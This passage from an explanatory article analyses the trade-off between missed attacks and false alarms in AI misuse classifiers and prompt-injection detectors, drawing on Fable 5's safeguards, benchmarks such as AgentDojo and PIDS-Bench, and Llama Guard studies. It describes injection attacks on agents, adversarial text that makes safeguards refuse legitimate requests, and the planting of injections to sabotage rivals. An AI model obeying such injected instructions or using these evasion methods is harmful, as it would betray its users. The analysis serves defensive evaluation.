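The order barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone. Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved this on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

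Anthropic argues that the bypass was minor. In its tests, several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. It describes the work as routine defensive security that the classifiers would normally have blocked only as a precaution. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but comparing against other models is the right test, because a missed request does little harm if the attacker could have got the same help elsewhere.

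Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It acknowledges that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. According to Anthropic, researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

The 99% figure is recall on one known technique, and recall on other attacks may be lower. The image detector trained on adaptive attacks, for example, often missed attacks of another kind. Anthropic's account of the redeployment gives neither an overall miss rate for Fable 5 nor a figure for the additional false alarms.

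If Anthropic is right that the reported work was harmless, blocking it did little to stop attackers and interrupted programmers more often. The company still had good reason to block it, because one reported bypass had made Fable 5 unavailable to every user for 19 days. The consequences of a miss for a developer can therefore be much worse than the harm the miss does to others, which encourages developers to set thresholds lower than the danger alone would justify.

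### Rewriting the rules for biology

On 7 August, Anthropic said that an update had reduced biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in its tests. Users could ask Fable 5 about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology with far fewer interruptions. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained restricted, so the model was still unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

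Anthropic achieved this reduction by rewriting the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, asking experts to comment, and retraining the classifier on new examples. Raising the threshold could have achieved the same reduction, but it would have moved the operating point along the same ROC curve and probably missed more attacks. Retraining changes the scores that requests get. The classifier can learn that a question about a patient's blood test is safe even when it mentions a toxin, and let it through without also letting through a request to make the toxin.

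Retraining can therefore reduce false alarms without missing more attacks, but a fall in alarms doesn't prove that this happened. Anthropic's illustration shows the boundary between blocked and allowed requests moving towards the harmful end, as raising the threshold would also do. The new rules also changed what the classifier was supposed to block. The 85% may come partly from more accurate classification, partly from a more permissive boundary and partly from a narrower definition of what to block.

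To separate these effects, readers would need to know what share of dangerous requests the classifier missed before and after the update. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would still "generally" respond to harmful research and to dual-use research, which has both beneficial and harmful applications. The main text of its announcement quantifies the update's benefit but gives no miss rate, so it doesn't show whether the classifier now misses more attacks.

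Even a very small increase in misses could matter. For every million biology requests that the old classifier would have diverted, the new one diverts about 850,000 fewer. If each wrongful diversion costs a user $1, the update saves $850,000. Under the earlier assumption that a dangerous answer does $1 million of harm on average, a single extra miss would outweigh that saving. If the average harm were $10,000, the update would be worthwhile even with 80 extra misses. A test with a few hundred questions cannot detect a difference of one in a million, so Anthropic had to rely partly on judgment.

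The size of the reduction shows how imprecise the launch classifier was. If the update missed no additional attacks, at least 85% of the old diversions were false alarms. The true share was surely higher, because most people who ask about virology or drug design aren't attackers either.

### Falling back to a weaker model

When a classifier on Fable 5 blocks a request, the user can usually still get an answer from one of Anthropic's less capable Opus models. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, which covers Fable 5 and its successors up to Fable 5.2, blocked biology requests go to Opus 5 and blocked offensive cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8. The user sees a notice, and a label shows which model answered.

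Falling back to a weaker model instead of refusing makes a false alarm less harmful, which justifies a lower threshold. If a refusal costs a user $1 and a weaker answer costs 10 cents, the threshold should be about ten times lower. The user's actual loss depends on the question. Opus 5 can probably explain a blood test nearly as well as Fable 5, but a chemist designing a drug may need an ability that Opus 5 lacks. An attacker also gets the weaker model's answer, so fallback is safe only if that model can't provide dangerous help or has adequate safeguards of its own. The Opus models have separate safeguards and may also refuse.

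The switch is more of a nuisance than it sounds, because the conversation stays on Opus until the user changes back, and the old request may then set off the classifier again. Companies that build products on Anthropic's programming interface get the fallback only if they set it up. Anthropic also charges for some requests blocked before the model answers, including those in biology, to make coordinated attacks on its safeguards more expensive. It chose the categories where it has the fewest false positives, but a biologist whose harmless question sets off the classifier still pays for it.

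The classifiers read everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user didn't write can cause a block. An attacker could exploit this to cause false alarms.

### Different thresholds for different users

A company that uses a single threshold for all users ignores what it may know about them. A request for code that exploits a security flaw is more worrying from a new anonymous account than from a bank's security team. By the cost rule, the company should set different thresholds for different users, because the probability of an attack depends on who is asking as well as on what they ask. If vetted users are 100 times less likely to be attackers than the general public, a request with a one-in-1,000 chance of being malicious when it comes from the public has only about a one-in-100,000 chance when it comes from a vetted user.

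OpenAI runs access programmes for biology and cybersecurity. Organisations that pass its checks get help with some dual-use work that it blocks for everyone else, though its monitors still block the most dangerous requests. This access can make a very large difference. OpenAI tested Astra on tasks that defenders need, with and without the permissions of Daybreak Blue, its cybersecurity programme.

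| Task | Completed with standard access | Completed with Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code to demonstrate a security flaw | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulating an attack to test defences | 7.4% | 76.9% |

Defenders write such demonstrations to find out which flaws are urgent, so without special access they lose nearly all of Astra's help with that task. Daybreak Blue doesn't remove every limit. Even with its permissions, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the requests in another test, which covered a much broader range of cybersecurity tasks.

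OpenAI also makes the model more cautious with accounts it considers risky. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the model's release, the company said it expected the safeguards to create more friction at first than it ultimately wanted. It warned that they might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

Anthropic has a verification programme for cybersecurity work with its Opus models. It has also introduced a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with biology safeguards that allow more of their work.

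Vetting moves some of the mistakes to the application process. A company may turn away a well-meaning student or small laboratory, or admit someone who later misuses the access. A thief who takes over a vetted account gets its permissions, so OpenAI requires individual members to turn on stronger account security before they can use Daybreak Blue. The programmes also help only people who know about them and are willing to apply, and someone who asks one unusual question about a toxin will probably accept the refusal instead.

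### How much a block achieves

SecureBio's tests of 52 models suggest that developers can often improve recall without refusing many more harmless questions. The share of dangerous questions that models refused ranged from under 10% to almost all, yet nearly every model answered nearly every harmless question. The lowest score on the harmless questions was 75%. When Google added a safeguard to Gemini 3.1 Pro, refusals of dangerous questions rose by almost 30%, and the model answered as many harmless questions as before.

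Models that refused more of the dangerous questions also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones, but mainly those closest to a dangerous subject. SecureBio concludes that clearer definitions of what is dangerous could reduce these errors. This supports Anthropic's decision to rewrite its rules, and it weakens the case for continuing to block nearly all of biology once the new rules are written.

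The same tests support a stronger objection to strict classifiers, which is that blocked attackers can turn to open-weight models. Anyone can download one and run it without the developer's monitors, and none of those SecureBio tested refused even half of the dangerous questions. SecureBio estimates that open-weight models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. If three-quarters of the attackers a classifier blocks can get equally good help from an open-weight model, blocking them prevents only a quarter of the harm, and the threshold should be about four times higher.

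The objection is weakest for abilities that only the newest models have. For a few months, an attacker can't get those abilities elsewhere, and defenders can use the time to find and repair the flaws the attacker would have exploited. Classifiers are therefore most valuable when they guard these abilities. As open-weight models catch up, blocking the same requests prevents less harm, but each false alarm still hurts legitimate users just as much.

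## Prompt-injection detectors: rare attacks, heavy traffic and false alarms caused on purpose

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to carry out a task, such as reading email, browsing the web or paying a bill. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, hoping the agent will obey them. For example, an attacker could write a product review that instructs a shopping agent to forward the user's emails to a stranger. Prompt-injection detectors protect the user from text somebody else wrote, unlike misuse classifiers, which are meant to detect users who want to do harm.

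Most of these detectors are small classifiers that screen every email, web page or database record before it reaches the agent. After an alarm, the system usually discards the flagged text, or stops the task and asks a person what to do. A missed attack could make the agent send the user's money to a criminal. A false alarm only interrupts a task, but agents read so much harmless text that even a low false positive rate (FPR) can interrupt many tasks.

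### Recall at a fixed false positive rate

Developers have mostly judged these detectors by their F1 score at a default threshold, usually 0.5, on a test set in which about half the inputs are attacks. A detector with 98% recall and an FPR of 5% has an F1 score of 0.97 on such a test, but in real use it would interrupt one harmless input in 20.

A prompt-injection detector, like a detector of tampered scans, can have a high area under the ROC curve (AUC) but poor recall at a low FPR. Akinrele and Gowda (2026) therefore argue in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* for testing detectors under strict limits on false positives, because harmless prompts often make up most real traffic.

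Researchers now often set every detector to the same FPR, commonly 1%, and compare the fraction of attacks each one catches. This applies the Neyman–Pearson method, and unlike an F1 score, the result doesn't depend on how common attacks are in the test set.

How good a detector looks can depend heavily on the false-alarm rate at which it is tested. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested PIGuard, a detector from 2025, on text that agents receive from their tools. At its default threshold, PIGuard caught nearly three-quarters of the attacks but flagged 20% of the harmless outputs. At a threshold high enough that it flagged only 1% of the harmless outputs, it caught 2.1% of the attacks.

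The default threshold could still be the better of those two under the cost rule. If one output in 1,000 is an attack, the break-even ratio is roughly 999 × 19 / 71.5, so the default is better whenever a miss is more than about 265 times as harmful as a false alarm. The 1% limit is useful for comparing detectors, but it isn't the right setting for every system. Neither threshold is a good choice here, because other detectors in the same test caught most of the attacks at an FPR of 1%.

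### From 89% precision to 7%

In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested seven detectors, including three they had trained. The best of those three had an F1 score of 0.988 on a test set in which 53% of the inputs were attacks. Shire and Kim then calculated what its precision would be if attacks were a smaller share of the inputs. The last column is derived from their figures.

| Benign inputs to attacks | Precision | False alarms per attack caught |
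|---|---|---|
| 90:10 | 89.3% | 0.12 |
| 99:1 | 43.1% | 1.3 |
| 999:1 | 7.0% | 13.3 |

The detector and its threshold are the same in every row. If r is the number of benign inputs per attack, the formula for precision becomes

precision = 1 / (1 + r × FPR/recall).

At 90:10, r is 9. A precision of 0.893 therefore implies that FPR/recall is (1/0.893 − 1)/9, or about 0.0133. At 999:1, the same ratio gives

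1 / (1 + 999 × 0.0133) = 1/14.3 = 7.0%.

It also reproduces the middle row, so one number explains the whole fall.

At a ratio of 999:1, the developers should work on reducing false alarms rather than missed attacks. The detector's recall was already about 98%, and raising it to 100% would increase precision only from 7.0% to about 7.1%. For half the alarms to be real, the FPR would have to fall to about 0.1%, a thirteenth of its present level. Even the usual 1% limit on FPR is lenient here, because a detector that caught every attack at that FPR would have a precision of only 9%.

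Shire and Kim call 999:1 realistic, but they didn't measure it in real traffic. The true ratio surely varies a great deal, because an agent that reads public forums will encounter more attacks than one that reads only its owner's spreadsheets.

### Harmless text about attacks

An average FPR also doesn't show which harmless inputs set off the alarm. Shire and Kim took 872 harmless prompts about security, instructions and similar subjects from public collections. The same detector flagged 31.4% of them, compared with 1.2% of ordinary harmless inputs.

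A higher threshold doesn't solve this. The researchers combined these prompts with 600 harder ones they had written. In one version of the detector, 63% of the combined set scored 0.1 or less and 32% scored 0.9 or more, so most of the false alarms scored far above any sensible threshold. They also tried every threshold on their three detectors. None brought the FPR on the public prompts down to 10% while keeping an F1 score of at least 0.95. The lowest average they reached was 22.6%.

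Certain words probably cause these false alarms. One of the three detectors is simple enough for the researchers to see which words it relies on, and it treats "disregard", "instructions" and "hidden" as strong signs of an attack. It rated a request for help making a legal research tool resist hijacking as 85% likely to be an attack. The other two detectors, both neural networks, may rely on similar words, but the researchers didn't show this.

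Training on more harmless examples greatly reduced false alarms only on test prompts that resembled those examples. Shire and Kim added 419 harmless prompts full of security language to the training data. The best detector's FPR fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on the test prompts they had written, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the public ones. A developer who tested only on prompts they had written themselves would wrongly conclude that the problem was gone. Training on prompts like the public ones might work better, but the researchers haven't tried it.

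They warn against treating 31.4% as a forecast for ordinary traffic. If 1% of a company's harmless requests were about security, the overall false-positive rate would rise only from 1.2% to about 1.5%. But the security staff would still have nearly a third of their requests blocked, much as biologists get most of the false alarms from misuse classifiers.

### Fifteen detectors on the text that agents read

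An agent's detector mostly screens tool output, such as calendar entries, lists of payments and confirmation messages, rather than prompts. PIGuard classified, with complete confidence, a message confirming a changed password as an attack.

Liu tested 15 detectors on such text, using two collections of simulated tasks. AgentDojo covers email, travel, banking and workplace chat, and τ-bench covers customer service for a shop and an airline. Both include the correct tool calls for each task, and Liu made those calls without any AI model, so the outputs were certain to be harmless. This produced 339 outputs from 97 AgentDojo tasks and 1,533 from 675 τ-bench tasks.

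Liu then planted published attacks in the simulated data and made the same calls again. An output counted as an attack if it differed from the clean version. The main AgentDojo test had 432 such outputs and the τ-bench test had 584. A third collection, BIPIA, supplied 2,435 emails, tables and pieces of code with attacks inserted, and 1,200 without.

The table shows seven of the detectors. A clean task counts as flagged if the detector flags any of the task's outputs at the default threshold, because one alarm is enough to stop it. The recall figures use whatever threshold gives an FPR of 1% on that collection.

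| Detector | Clean tasks flagged, AgentDojo | Clean tasks flagged, τ-bench | Recall at 1% FPR, AgentDojo | Recall at 1% FPR, τ-bench | Recall at 1% FPR, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 1.6% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.1% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 2.1% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 17.5% | 67.7% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
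| Sheltron | 28.9% | 6.7% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| PIGuard | 59.8% | 20.9% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 69.1% | 80.3% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

A detector's recall on one collection is a poor guide to its recall on another. Of the 15 detectors, PIGuard ranked first on BIPIA and thirteenth on AgentDojo. Its published training data explain the difference, since they include 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. They also include 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing attacks it had trained on and 55.8% of those containing attacks it hadn't, so training on an attack's wording didn't help it find the attack inside a shop's product record. Horizon-Labs, which was trained on tool outputs with planted instructions, ranked first on both agent collections, and Liu found none of the test attacks in the training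 data that could be checked.

False alarms were more predictable. Detectors that often flagged clean outputs in AgentDojo tended to do so in τ-bench as well, but their false alarms on ordinary prose did not predict this. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of AgentDojo's clean outputs. Before choosing a detector, an operator can measure its false-alarm rate by running it on the agent's own harmless outputs, which requires no attacks.

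Liu set each threshold for a 1% false-positive rate on the same outputs used for the test, which favours the detectors. In AgentDojo, 1% is only about six of 585 clean outputs, so the recall figures are less exact than they look. Horizon-Labs had no false alarms on 339 outputs, but its true false-positive rate could still be nearly 0.9%. All the attacks were fixed in advance, and an attacker who practised on a detector would get more attacks through.

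The low scores on BIPIA are less worrying than they seem, because many of its attacks ask for something unrelated but harmless. PIGuard caught 93% of those, and no other detector caught more than 39%. Every attack in AgentDojo tries to make the agent take an action, such as sending money, so a miss there would usually do more harm.

### Detectors that err in opposite directions

Recall alone is not enough to judge a detector, because detectors with similar recall can have very different FPRs. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (Rai, 2026) tested detectors on 659 artificial examples of text that an AI system might retrieve to answer a question. Prompt Guard, which Meta released in 2024, had a recall of 90.0% and an FPR of 69.0%. ProtectAI v2 had a recall of 88.8% and an FPR of 7.0%.

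In that test, Prompt Guard caught about four more of the 311 attacks than ProtectAI's detector did, so a buyer who looked only at recall would pick it. But it also wrongly flagged about 212 more of the 342 harmless texts. At one attack per 1,000 inputs, choosing Prompt Guard would make sense only if a miss were about 52,000 times as harmful as a false alarm.

The ranking reversed on Liu's customer-service outputs, where ProtectAI v2 flagged 66.9% of the clean ones and the first Prompt Guard flagged 4.8%. On AgentDojo, both flagged about 30%. Each detector reacts to different features of harmless text, so neither is consistently more cautious than the other.

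Unlike its predecessor, Prompt Guard 2 raises few false alarms, but it misses many attacks. Its two versions flagged at most 0.6% of clean outputs in Liu's tests, though the larger one missed 63% of the attacks in Shire and Kim's main test. That miss rate may be acceptable for an agent that can only summarise articles, but an agent that can make payments needs a detector that catches more attacks, or another protection behind this one.

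Rai attributes Prompt Guard's false alarms to missing context. A command to delete files is normal in a computer manual but suspicious in a news article, and Prompt Guard isn't given the user's request. Rai's own detector takes both the user's request and the retrieved text as input, and had a recall of 99.4% and an FPR of 2.6%. When Rai withheld the request, recall fell only to 98.7% and the FPR rose only to 3.8%, so most of the detector's advantage over Prompt Guard probably came from training on examples made in the same way as the test examples.

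A small detector trained for the task can raise fewer false alarms than a larger general-purpose model. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 38,675 pairs of web pages, one page with an injection and one without, and took most of the injections from real websites. When they asked 16 models whether a page contained an attack, GPT-6 Astra had the highest F1 score, but it wrongly flagged between 13.8% and 15.1% of the clean pages, depending on the page's format. Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly flagged fewer than 5% of the pages but caught fewer attacks. A much smaller detector that they trained on similar pairs wrongly flagged between 1.35% and 7.40%, and its F1 score was higher than GPT-6 Astra's in every format.

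### How false alarms add up over a long document

Some detectors split a document into overlapping pieces, called windows, and flag the whole document if any window scores above the threshold. This helps them find a short attack in a long text, but every window is another chance of a false alarm. Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, give the formula. If a harmless window causes a false alarm with probability p, and the errors are independent, a document with N windows causes at least one with probability

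1 − (1 − p)^N.

Their detector reads 15 words at a time and moves forward five words between windows. In their example, a 2,000-word document has 402 windows. An FPR of 1% per window then becomes

1 − (1 − 0.01)^402 ≈ 98%

per document. The detector would flag almost every long document, although its FPR per window looks respectable.

The researchers observed this on 500 harmless documents of each length, with the threshold fixed at 0.5. The table gives the number of windows in harmless documents, which is four fewer than in documents with an attack inserted.

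| Words | Windows | Harmless documents flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 6.4% |
| 100 | 18 | 30.6% |
| 500 | 98 | 85.6% |
| 1,000 | 198 | 98.4% |
| 2,000 | 398 | 100% |

Between 100 and 1,000 words, all these figures imply an FPR of about 2% per window, so the formula fits this detector well.

An operator can work backwards from the share of harmless documents that it can afford to have flagged. If that share is α, the FPR per window should be

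1 − (1 − α)^(1/N),

which is close to α/N when α is small. To flag 1% of harmless documents with 402 windows, the detector may flag only about one harmless window in 40,000. A 100-word document with 18 windows allows about one in 1,800. The threshold should therefore rise with the length of the document.

False alarms accumulate over a whole task in the same way. The AgentDojo tasks needed only about 3.5 tool outputs each, yet ProtectAI v2's false alarms on 30.1% of outputs affected 69.1% of tasks. At an FPR of 1% per output, an agent that reads 100 outputs per task would meet at least one false alarm in 63% of its tasks. If each of those outputs had 402 windows, an operator who wanted to interrupt only 1% of harmless tasks could allow about one false alarm in four million windows.

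Errors are often not independent. If a footer that appears on every page confuses the detector, false alarms will fall in fewer tasks than the formula predicts. The formula's limit is then stricter than necessary, and operators can correct it by testing the detector on their own documents.

A stricter threshold can prevent false alarms while letting few additional attacks through. In the 2,000-word documents, Szczepaniak and colleagues could set a threshold that caught 96.8% of attacks without flagging any of the 500 harmless documents. Catching the remaining 3.2% would have meant flagging 29.6% of the harmless ones. However, these attacks came from the same generator as the detector's training examples, and the researchers say the detector isn't hardened against attackers who adapt to it.

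### False alarms caused on purpose

The false alarms above were all accidental, but attackers can also cause them deliberately. *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2025) studies attacks that make a safeguard refuse a victim's legitimate requests. Its main target is Llama Guard, a series of classifiers from Meta that check conversations for unsafe content. These classifiers aren't prompt-injection detectors, but they also sit between a user and a model and can block requests.

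In this scenario, an attacker who can't break into the company's server adds a short piece of text to the victim's requests, typically by altering a template that the victim's software attaches to each one. The attacker could exploit a flaw in that software, or the victim could download a template from someone dishonest. The text looks meaningless or harmless, but it makes the safeguard treat the whole request as unsafe.

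With full access to Llama Guard 3, which anyone can download, the researchers produced text of about 30 characters that made it reject more than 97% of legitimate requests, including general questions, mathematics and programming. Averaged over seven versions of the test, the attack's success rate was 76% on the first Llama Guard, 90% on the second and 93% on the third. False alarms were therefore easier to cause in the newer versions, perhaps because developers had tested them mainly for missed attacks.

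The attack's success rate depends heavily on the attacker's access to the safeguard. An attacker who could only send requests to Llama Guard 3 and observe its answers succeeded about 85% of the time when the added text was in a fixed place, and 51% when its place varied. On GPT-4o, which the researchers couldn't inspect, the same approach never exceeded 16%. Text designed for Llama Guard 3 worked on GPT-4o only 0.7% of the time. The attack was also weaker on long requests, where the added text is a smaller part of the input.

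Someone who can already alter a victim's software could simply make it crash, but an induced false alarm is harder to trace because the victim sees an ordinary refusal and may blame the AI company. Zhang and colleagues suggest that users who notice a sudden rise in refusals should inspect what their software sends. That would reveal the added text, and deleting it would end the attack.

Changing the safeguard was less successful. Two published defences made the attack less effective, but they reduced the safeguard's recall on unsafe requests to below 30% and raised its ordinary FPR above 10%. An operator who adopted either defence would prevent some induced false alarms but miss most unsafe requests.

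Guardrails built on current language models have a related weakness. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *From Shield to Target* that attackers can overload these guardrails, which denies service to users or, if the system fails open, leaves them unprotected.

### What the alarm should trigger

Sabotage is easier against an agent that reads public text than in Zhang and colleagues' scenario, because the attacker doesn't have to touch the victim's software. Suppose a shopping agent abandons its task whenever its detector finds an injection. A dishonest seller could post an obvious injection in the reviews of a rival's product, and every such agent that read them would stop before buying it. The detector would be correct each time, so neither a lower FPR nor a higher threshold would help. The attacker would be exploiting the system's response to a detection, as in the bus-off attack on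 cars.

Removing only the flagged review would defeat this sabotage and make accidental false alarms less harmful, because the agent would lose one opinion about a product and could still finish the task. Removal is riskier when the flagged text is the only copy of something the user needs, such as an invoice. In that case, the agent could show the user the text without acting on it.

When there are many alarms, the response to each one still has to take little time or money. Suppose one tool output in 100,000 contains an attack. Even Horizon-Labs' detector, with 82.2% recall on AgentDojo at an FPR of 1%, would raise about 1,200 false alarms for each attack it caught. If the user had to spend ten seconds on a confirmation for every alarm, that would take more than three hours per attack caught. If every alarm ended a task and wasted $5 of work, the loss would be about $6,000 per attack caught.

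Whether that cost is worth paying depends on how many of the attacks would have worked. Chen and colleagues report that injections from their collection succeeded on only a few percent of tasks when replayed unchanged. If 3% succeed, the detector raises about 40,000 false alarms for each successful attack it prevents, and ending the task at every false alarm would cost about $200,000. But when the researchers rewrote the injections using the agents' own responses, the success rate rose to as much as 95%. Against attackers who do this, the detector prevents far more successful attacks for the same number of false alarms, provided that it still recognises the rewritten text.

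An operator can avoid many of these problems by basing the response to a suspicious input on what the agent is about to do. The agent doesn't need to stop for a suspicious sentence in a news article if it is only summarizing the article for its user. But if it has read that sentence and is about to transfer money to a new account, even a small chance of an attack justifies asking the user first. The detector can use a low threshold for such transfers because the agent makes few of them and the user can dismiss each false alarm in a few seconds.
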